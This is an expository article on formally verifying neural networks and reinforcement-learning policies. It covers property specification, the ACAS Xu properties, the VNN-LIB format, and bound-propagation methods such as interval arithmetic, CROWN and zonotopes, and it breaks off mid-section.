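# Verifying neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents: methods, guarantees and limits

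## What verification asks and why learned systems resist it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Chip makers use it on processor designs, and programmers have produced verified compilers and operating-system kernels. Since about 2010, researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are functions whose numerical settings come from training on data, and to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards how to act in an environment. These learned systems have been much harder to verify than ordinary software.

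A verifier takes three things, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016): a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. It returns yes or no, and a no normally comes with a concrete run of the system that breaks the property. For a network on its own the environment drops out and the property has a simple shape. Write f for the network, X for the inputs over which someone makes the claim (the input set) and Y for the acceptable outputs. The property is then

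$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y,$$

and a counterexample is any x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y.

Testing f on one input shows whether a claim holds for that input but doesn't show whether it holds for the rest of the set, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the toy example of a function that adds 1 to its input and a claim that every input up to 0.1 produces an output of at most 1. A tester could try a million negative numbers without seeing a failure, but the input 0.1 gives 1.1 and refutes the claim. If the claim covered only inputs up to 0, one line of algebra would prove it for infinitely many numbers at once.

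A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines both terms slightly more strictly. It also requires a sound verifier to report only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to find a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. Many fast tools are sound but incomplete, so a property they fail to prove may still be true, and a report of "unsafe" may be what *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a false alarm.

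### Programs with a plan and networks without one

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes factorials. According to Albarghouthi, Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a small lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof that the program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. The method works because a programmer put each instruction there for a reason, and the lemma more or less follows from that reason.

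A neural network also consists of small instructions. Verification research usually studies feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through a stack of layers in one direction. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights, a vector of biases and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases and applies the activation function to the result. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron in a layer produces one of the layer's output numbers. The last layer often omits the ReLU.

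Bollig compares two tiny networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In one, the neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Turing's method works on this network. ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always equals x₂, so these two neurons pass x₂ along. The remaining neuron adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. The network therefore returns the larger of its two inputs for all real numbers.

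The other network has these weights:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$$

$$\text{output} = 0.24h_1 + 0.84h_2 + 0.97h_3 + 0.07$$

Bollig remarks that it is "less clear" what this one computes, and evaluates it three times: (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79. Each output is close to the larger input, so a tester would guess that the network approximates the maximum, but it does not when both inputs are negative. The ReLU values are never negative and the output weights are all positive, so the output cannot fall below 0.07. For (−5, −3), the network returns 0.07, but the maximum is −3.

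But a narrower claim is true: if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is within 1 of the larger input. None of the three neurons has a purpose that we could state as a lemma, but we can prove the claim by cases. For these inputs, the argument of h₁ is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The other two neurons can each be on (positive) or off (zero). In each on-off pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest error is easy to find.

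| h₂ | h₃ | Output | Largest error, inputs from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| on | off | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| off | on | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 0.853, at (10, 0) |
| off | off | 0.0792x₁ + 0.048x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 (possible only at (0, 0)) |

The four rows cover every input in the square, so the claim holds. The proof does not require knowing what any neuron is for. Much of neural network verification works this way, covering every case without explaining the role of each part.

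### Agents

A reinforcement-learning agent makes decisions over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the usual formal description: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is the function that picks an action based on the current state. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The policy is now usually a neural network, so everything above about networks applies to it too.

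Verification needs a property separate from the reward. Formal methods typically check requirements that a system either meets or fails, while machine learning minimizes costs or maximizes rewards, a mismatch that Seshia and colleagues point out. A policy with an excellent average reward may still drive into a wall from one unusual starting state.

### Four obstacles

Nobody can precisely specify most of the tasks for which people train networks. Bollig observes that an animal classifier is correct when it recognises a dog as a dog, but that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about machine learning in general: people use it when they have examples of inputs and outputs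 but no general algorithm. The paper adds that in most cases the inputs a network will meet in operation have no precise definition either, so specifications usually cover only small regions around the training examples.

Researchers therefore settle for verifying partial properties. The most studied is local robustness, which requires that a network's decision stay the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Proving this shows that the decision is stable but not that it is correct, since a network could classify an image of a dog and every nearby image as a cat. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the difficulty by specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of the learned part, for example by requiring that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is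 easy to state, but the proof must then also cover the sensors, the car and the traffic.

Neural networks are also opaque, which would make them hard to verify even with a perfect specification. Albarghouthi expects proofs about networks to follow Turing's pattern of one lemma per operation, and in a sense they can, since a verifier can bound the output of each neuron in turn. But a person doesn't know beforehand what useful statement to make about each part of a network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues argue in *Vehicle* that this makes networks a poor match for interactive theorem provers, programs in which a person builds a proof in modules and the machine checks every step. By their account, the largest network verified purely in such a prover has a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers have proved properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

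Automatic verifiers for ordinary software struggle as well. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the share of problems they solved fell to single-digit percentages once the code contained a whole network, and that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle. The specialised solvers do better because they exploit the fact that networks use few kinds of operation, mostly weighted sums and ReLUs. Even so, the figure of millions does not guarantee that a particular network can be verified, because the work depends heavily on how many cases remain open.

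The number of cases can grow very quickly. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call a ReLU neuron stable if the bounds on its input stay on one side of zero over the whole input set, and unstable if they allow both signs. The small network above had one stable neuron and two unstable ones, which gave four cases. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so a hundred unstable neurons can give about 10³⁰. The networks in their study have seven layers of 200 neurons, which is tiny by current standards.

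Verification is difficult because of the computation it requires, even though an answer always exists in principle. Bollig shows that a formula describing a ReLU network grows only polynomially with the network, with one either-or condition per ReLU neuron, and that an algorithm can decide whether a property in his specification language holds. But Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case time for an exact answer grows exponentially with network size, and the problem is NP-hard. Faster methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others. Each unstable neuron makes the over-approximation less precise, and the losses compound from layer to layer until the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything. A larger input set tends to make more neurons unstable, so claims about more inputs are also harder to prove.

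Verifying an agent involves more than its network, because the policy's actions help determine which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's input set is fixed during verification. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy may be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors accumulate. For example, a robot that drifts one centimetre to the left at each step passes any single-step check with a ten-centimetre tolerance, but it eventually reaches the wall.

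The object to verify is then the closed loop, made up of the policy and the environment its actions change. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes such a claim as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, the model M satisfies the property P. The proof no longer applies where the real environment differs from E. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that E should contain, let alone all the ways they can behave.

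### Three meanings of non-determinism

Verification papers use "non-deterministic" for quite different situations, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge what a proof guarantees.

One meaning is chance, where each possible outcome has a probability. For example, a wheel slips on 5% of moves, or the policy itself draws its action at random. A verifier can then assess how likely a failure is, typically by giving an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

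In formal verification, a nondeterministic model lists what may happen next without attaching probabilities. Seshia and colleagues explain that engineers have long modelled poorly known environments this way, usually allowing more behaviour than can really occur. A safety proof is then a strong result, because it must hold for every sequence of events the model allows, however improbable. But a counterexample may describe something that never happens, and for urban traffic Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless.

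Daggitt and colleagues' own demonstration shows how easily the two are confused. A network steers a simulated car along a road 6 units wide in a cross-wind. They prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. They describe the environment as stochastic, but the wind has no probability distribution. Its changes are bounded and otherwise unrestricted, which is unresolved choice, so the theorem covers the worst permitted sequence of gusts. It doesn't estimate the danger if the wind speed shifts by more than the bound.

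Numerical non-determinism occurs when the same network produces different outputs from the same input because the computer rounds or orders the arithmetic differently. Even a careful model of the environment does not account for it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite discrepancies between the real-number version of a network used in verification and the finite-precision version used in training, so a proof about the idealised function does not automatically carry over to the program that runs.

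### One proof, one set of weights

Every entry in the table of cases above depends on the network's exact weights. Suppose further training changes only the output weight of h₃, from 0.97 to 0.99. Among Bollig's three sample inputs, the output for (3, 2) rises from 3.049 to 3.070, and the other two outputs stay exactly the same. At (10, 0), though, the output rises to 11.059, so the error exceeds 1 and the property that held before is now false. Ordinary retraining changes many weights at once and produces a different network, to which the old proof does not apply.

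In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) stress that even benign updates can have unintended consequences, such as the loss of abilities the model learned earlier. They propose certifying a whole region of weight values in advance and pushing every update back into that region, so that the guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement-learning policies. Staying inside the region limits what the agent can learn. SafeAdapt's least compute-intensive bounding method also grows looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region and leaves the agent less room to adapt.

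Changes in the environment also invalidate proofs, though sometimes only in part. *VeRecycle* (2025) recovers guarantees for stochastic systems after a local change in their behavior, using about a thousandth of the computation of full recertification, and in some scenarios the recovered guarantees are competitive with new ones. But reuse is not always dependable, even in the easier task of carrying proof work from one query to related queries on the same network. Das and colleagues found that success there varied widely with the network and its training. Their tool, which skips reuse where it is unlikely to help, ran on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse technique.

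A claim that a network "has been verified" must therefore specify the exact weights. A fine-tuned copy needs a new proof unless its weights remain within a region that has already been certified.

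## Writing a property that a verifier can check

Requirements usually start as informal goals, such as "keep the car on the road". To check one, someone has to translate it into an input set and an output condition for the network, and then show that any network meeting the condition also achieves the goal. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) works through these steps for the simulated car in a cross-wind.

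The car's network takes two sensor readings of its sideways position, the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity, f(x, y). The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line and a reading can be wrong by up to 0.25, so both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 while the car is on the road. The input set is all pairs (x, y) within those bounds.

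The output condition comes from the model of the car's motion. If the car is now at position p and was at q one step earlier, its next position is 2p − q + f(x, y), plus the next shift in wind speed, which is at most 1. Using the readings x and y in place of p and q adds an error of at most 0.5 + 0.25. Out of the half-width of 3, this leaves 1.25 for everything else, and the property is

$$\text{if } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25, \text{ then } |f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25.$$

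The property includes neither the road nor the wind, so a network verifier can check it without a model of either. If the property holds, a car that is on the road stays there for one more step and, by induction, for every later step.

The writer still has to convert the bounds to the network's input scale, on which −4 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Verifiers search for counterexamples, so the writer also has to state the violation instead of the requirement. The quantity inside the absolute-value bars can be too large or too small, so the writer needs two queries, one for each case. If neither has a solution, the property is proved. Daggitt remarks that nobody wants to write such queries by hand.

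### Local robustness

Local robustness needs no model of the world. Take an input x̂ to which a classifier assigns class c, and write f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x. The classifier is locally robust at x̂ within distance ε if

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and every class } j \ne c,\quad f_c(x) > f_j(x).$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single coordinate, so the input set is a box centred on x̂. For an image and ε = 1/255, every colour value of every pixel can change at once by up to one step on the usual 256-level scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark that uses a box of this size for small colour photographs. A counterexample is any image in the box for which some other class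 scores at least as high as c.

Cordeiro and colleagues write robustness differently, as a bound on how far the outputs can move:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \varepsilon,\quad \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta.$$

Neither version of robustness implies the other. If two classes score 5.0 and 4.9, changing each score by 0.1 can swap them, so the decision may flip even though the outputs stay within δ = 0.1. Conversely, all the scores may change a lot without changing their order. Someone who reads that a network is "robust" therefore needs to know which formula the verifier checked.

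### Aircraft and robots

The best-known properties that go beyond robustness concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

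Property 3, as Cordeiro and colleagues put it in words, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In numbers, the input set is this box:

| Input | Range in Property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly opposite) |
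| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score:

$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}}).$$

The input set covers far fewer situations than the property's English description. An intruder 2,000 feet ahead fits the description but lies outside the input set. At the speeds in the set, two aircraft meeting head-on approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. A proof of Property 3 covers that moment but not the seconds before it.

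Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and Properties 5 to 10 to one network each, giving 186 queries, which Ladner and colleagues still use as a benchmark. The original solving times ranged from seconds to days. A counterexample can reveal a fault in the property rather than in the network. Property 2, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It fails on 35 of the networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

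For a reinforcement-learning agent, Marzari and colleagues use a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy takes the lidar distances and some information about the goal, and scores three actions: forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂). When an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must never choose "forward". The input set is a box around one such reading, wide enough to contain the sensor noise, and the output condition is

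$$\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0.$$

Marzari and colleagues note that safety and robustness may coincide in a case like this, and that an ordinary network verifier can then check the policy without a model of the environment. The two properties still permit different behavior. Under the safety property, the robot may switch between left and right inside the box, which local robustness would forbid. Local robustness alone also would not rule out a policy that chooses "forward" throughout the box.

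The safe condition is easy to confuse with its violation. Marzari and colleagues use Y for the safe outputs in their lidar example, but for the unsafe outputs in their general definition of the problem. If someone copies the safe condition into a tool that expects the violation, the tool reports safe behaviour as a "counterexample".

### Pairs of inputs and whole state spaces

Some requirements compare two runs of the same network. Databases, for instance, use networks to estimate how many rows a query will return, and loosening a query's conditions can't reduce the true number. The estimate should therefore be monotonic:

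$$\text{for all } x, x' \text{ in the input set with } x \le x',\quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

Ladner and colleagues include monotonicity among their benchmark properties for such estimates and for networks that choose the quality of a video stream. To check monotonicity, the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of neurons.

Global robustness similarly requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, get similar outputs. If "similar" means "the same class", no useful classifier can satisfy this requirement, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues point to a weaker version based on confidence, which allows non-robust behaviour only near such boundaries.

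Other properties must hold in every state an agent could be in. The *cersyve* benchmark in the competition consists of safety certificates, which are networks that mark some states of a controlled system as safe. A certificate is valid if every state it marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint and leads, under the system's controller, to a state that is also marked as safe. A single exception makes the certificate invalid, so the input set is the entire bounded state space. Checking the whole space is feasible partly because the states have only two to six dimensions. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and verifiers normally check it only within tiny boxes of inputs.

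### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, a text format that accompanies a network stored in a separate file, usually of the type called ONNX. A query is a list of assertions about inputs and outputs. It is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true, and since the assertions describe a violation, "unsatisfiable" means "proved". Here is one of the two queries for the car, in the notation of version 2.0 and without its opening version line:

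```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (>= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 5.25))
```

The first four assertions define the input set in rescaled readings, and the last requires the quantity in the car's property to be 1.25 or more.

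Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. It could also refer to only one network, with one input and one output. Benchmark writers worked around the format's limits by changing the networks. Ladner and colleagues describe one benchmark whose writers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, so that a property could relate the two. In another, the writers built sines and cosines into the network because the format lacked them. Roy and colleagues object that the network file being verified is then no longer the one in use.

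Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise meaning for every query, which its designers checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Queries can also constrain values inside the network and declare several networks. The keyword *equal-to* marks two declarations as the same network file. A monotonicity query needs this because it constrains two inputs to be in order and their outputs to be out of order. The keyword *isomorphic-to* marks networks with the same structure but different weights, so a query can check that a retrained or compressed network still gives nearly the same output as the original on a stated input set. Solvers can use both declarations to carry bounds from one copy to another, which Roy and colleagues expect to improve efficiency drastically.

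Each variable also has a number type. If the type is *real*, as above, the solver is allowed to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, so its proof may not hold for the deployed program, which rounds its results.

Uptake of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. In 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track included a version 2.0 file, and four others came only in that version, although some tools fell back on the older format when they did not support a construct. The length of specifications remains a problem. Cordeiro and colleagues found that a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Version 2.0 still constrains inputs one number at a time, so its queries also grow with the size of the image.

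### Why nobody can write "no pedestrian is missed"

ACAS Xu properties can be written because each input is a physical quantity, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The value of a single pixel has no such meaning. The property "no pedestrian is missed" would need an input set containing every image that shows a pedestrian. That set is hard to define, and no extension of VNN-LIB can supply the definition.

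People can write a property about a single photograph. In a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, the property holds if, for every bounded change to the pixels of a given image, at least one predicted bounding box still locates the same object with enough confidence. The bound allows an astronomical number of images, almost all of which a person could not tell from the original. For a photograph of a pedestrian, a proof would show that faint noise can't make the detector miss that pedestrian. The proof would not cover the same person one step further left, because moving a figure changes many pixels by more than the bound allows.

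### Putting a generative model in front

One workaround replaces the pixel box by a set of images that differ in more meaningful ways. A generative model G turns a few numbers z into an image. Joining it to the network f under test gives one larger network with few inputs, and the property becomes

$$\text{for every } z \in Z,\quad f(G(z)) \in Y.$$

Ladner and colleagues include a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The joined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for changes in the surroundings. The benchmark's property requires the steering command to stay within a margin of the value given by a simple linear formula. Limits on the aircraft's position and heading can be written as ranges on the first two inputs, whereas they would be hopeless to express over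 pixels.

A second benchmark uses handwritten digits distorted by shear, a sideways slant. A generative model produces the slanted image from a clean digit and a code for the distortion. The verifier has to prove that the classifier labels the image correctly for every code in a ball around the average distortion for that digit.

Such a proof covers only the images that G can generate. If the taxiway model never learned to generate rain, the proof doesn't extend to rain. Even in conditions the model has learned, a real photograph will almost never exactly match a generated image, because the model's four inputs confine its images to a four-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Applying the result to the photograph means assuming that the network treats it like the nearest generated image, a robustness claim that needs its own proof. The model may also generate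 an image that doesn't match its input. If the input places the aircraft three metres from the centre line but the image shows it two metres away, the verifier will pair the steering command with the wrong position.

This dependence is especially clear in a third benchmark from the competition, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the two distances agree. Because both networks are learned, a proof shows only that they are consistent with each other, and they could both be wrong about real distances in the same way.

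### Proofs that establish very little

An input set can be so small that the proof has no practical value. The *MetaRoom* benchmark computes camera views from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room instead of using a learned generator, so its images are tied to real geometry. But *MetaRoom* gives typical sizes of 0.00001 metres for camera movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. That movement is ten micrometres, less than the width of a human hair, and a robot's camera moves further than that when the motor is running. These sets are useful for testing verifiers, but a robot builder would need sets many thousands of times larger.

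Other properties are true for trivial reasons. Under Roy and colleagues' rules, a query is unsatisfiable when no input makes all its assertions true together. If someone swaps two bounds and requires an input to be at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, no input qualifies, so the verifier correctly reports that the property is proved, whatever the network. Deleting the output assertions and running the query again can catch this mistake. The query should now be satisfiable, and if it isn't, the input set is empty.

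A useless network can also satisfy a property. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is locally robust at every point. A collision-avoidance network that never advises "clear of conflict" satisfies Property 3, and a robot that always turns left satisfies the lidar property. Safety properties therefore need to be paired with properties that require useful behaviour. One example is ACAS Xu's Property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower.

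Finally, a proof about vectors may not hold for the things those vectors represent. Suppose the car's software divided positions by 10 instead of 8 when rescaling them. Every reading would still fall inside the box that the solver examined, but the solver's formula would now describe different positions, so the car could leave the road despite the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. One of their examples is a yes-or-no input coded as 0 and 1. Allowing only those two values splits the problem into cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so people usually allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof over the wider set is still valid, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any possible answer. For text, the set may instead be too small, because a box around the vectors of some paraphrases may leave out other sentences with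 the same meaning.

### Properties without a specification

Cordeiro and colleagues call all these statements properties because they reserve "specification" for statements in a sufficiently general specification language. They say the field lacks a link between properties and specifications. Engineers who train a network for robustness encode the requirement in a training objective, while those who verify it write a separate query, and no common source guarantees that the two mean the same thing. Cordeiro and colleagues cite mismatches even for simple robustness. They propose writing the requirement once, in a language that a compiler can translate into both the objective and the query.

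Such a language would also have to connect the network to the system around it. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument into three proofs:

1. The network satisfies the property over vectors.
2. Any network that does so, together with the code that converts real quantities into vectors and back, satisfies a property about those quantities.
3. Any component with that second property makes the whole program satisfy its requirement.

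A VNN-LIB query expresses only the first part. For the car, the solver's two queries cover the first part, the rescaling belongs to the second, and the induction over time steps completes the third. Daggitt and colleagues wrote the car's property in Vehicle, which was the only attempt Cordeiro and colleagues knew of to support the second part in a programming language. Even in Vehicle, a person has to supply the model of the road and the wind, and the bounds of 0.25 for the sensor and 1 for the gusts.

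## Bounding a network's outputs

Once someone has written a property, the cheapest way to look for a proof is to bound what the network can output. A verifier starts from the ranges of the inputs and works out limits for every neuron, layer by layer. Researchers call this bound propagation. A network with two neurons is enough to show how it works and why it often falls short:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$$

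The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. This holds because y always equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, none of which can exceed 2.

### Interval arithmetic

The two neurons have inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs h₁ and h₂. Interval arithmetic computes a separate lower and upper bound for each of these values. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds.

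An upper bound of 4 is too high to prove the property. For y to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, but z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on x₂, so it adds two worst cases that can't happen together. Intervals are usually this loose unless the network has been trained to keep them tight.

### When a bound settles the question

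In this example, the over-approximation R runs from 0 to 4, and the forbidden set F contains every value from 2.5 upwards. If R and F did not overlap, the property would be proved, because R contains every output the network can produce. Because they do overlap, the check is inconclusive: the network may or may not produce the shared values. Here, no input produces any of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, give the same rule for properties of the form f(x) ≥ 0: a lower bound of at least 0 proves the property, and a negative lower bound is inconclusive.

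Bounds can also refute a property, but only when R lies entirely inside F, so that every input is a counterexample. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines reachability-based verification so that a policy violates a property if and only if R lies inside the unsafe set. The "only if" is wrong, because a policy can violate a property on just some inputs. For example, the input (1, 1) gives y = 2, which refutes the claim that y stays below 1.5, but R also contains safe values, so under this definition there is no violation. Tighter bounds would not help, since even the exact range, 0 to 2, contains safe values. Anyone who implemented the definition literally would pass every policy that is safe on at least one input. The survey's discussion does include the caveat that coarse bounds may neither certify nor refute a property.

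### A line above each neuron

Linear bounds keep the connection to the inputs that intervals lose. Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. The graph of ReLU over this range is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and the straight line between its two ends lies above it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

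$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The x₂ terms have cancelled, and the limit has fallen from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, but the formula x₁ + 2 proves the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5, which is three quarters of the input square.

The remaining slack comes from the gap between the line and ReLU's bent graph. Together with the limits h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the line encloses a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The neuron's actual pairs of z and h lie only on the two lower sides. At the input (1, 0), for example, each neuron outputs 1, but the triangle allows up to 1.5. Stable neurons add no slack, because ReLU is a straight line over their range.

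### How slack grows with depth

To draw the line for a neuron, the verifier first needs l and u, which it computes from the layers before. This is why losses compound from layer to layer, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out. Stacking the example on top of itself shows how fast. Define

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 1, \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - 1.$$

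Both p and q stay between −1 and 1, like the original inputs, so the output ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q) again has a true maximum of 2. Interval arithmetic, however, gives p and q a range of −1 to 3 and the output an upper bound of 10. A third stage of the same kind raises the interval bound to 28 and a fourth to 82, while the true maximum stays at 2. Linear bounds are tighter, but they also loosen as stages are added, from 3 for one stage to 5 for two.

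### CROWN's backward pass

The figure of 5 comes from a calculation that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, call CROWN. It begins with the output and replaces one layer at a time by straight lines until only the inputs remain. In the two-stage network, linear bounds can place p + q between −2 and 4 and p − q between −2 and 2. Drawing the upper line for each of the last two neurons gives

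$$\text{output} \le \tfrac{2}{3}(p + q + 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q) + 1.$$

Next, write p and q in terms of the first-stage neurons, with h₃ standing for ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

$$\text{output} \le \tfrac{4}{3}h_1 + \tfrac{7}{6}h_2 + \tfrac{1}{6}h_3 + 1.$$

Replacing each of these neurons by its own upper line leaves only the inputs:

$$\text{output} \le \tfrac{7}{6}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}x_2 + \tfrac{11}{3} \le 5.$$

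The verifier looks for the worst input only in the last step, after any cancellation between terms that share an input. The same procedure works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, with tangents and chords as the lines.

Every neuron had a positive weight in this calculation, so upper lines were enough. A neuron with a negative weight needs a line below it instead. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, since it never rises above ReLU. The choice matters, as the upper limit on p − q shows. This quantity equals h₂ − h₃, which is really just x₁ − x₂ and so never exceeds 2. With the upper line for h₂ and a lower line of slope α for h₃, the bound is

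$$h_2 - h_3 \le \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\right)(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2 + 2\alpha.$$

A slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 2, and a slope of 1 gives 4.

CROWN sets the lower line's slope to 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and ReLU. Here l and u are equally far from zero, so every slope leaves the same area, and CROWN uses 1, the worst choice for this bound. CROWN sets each neuron's slope separately, but the best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron's output.

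### Zonotopes and tuned slopes

Zonotopes are an older way to keep track of shared inputs. Each quantity is a fixed centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, and the same symbol can appear in several quantities. In the example, x₁ and x₂ can serve as symbols. Each unstable neuron adds a new symbol e for its uncertainty, so h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2 and h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₂/2. Their sum is x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2, which lies between −1 and 3.

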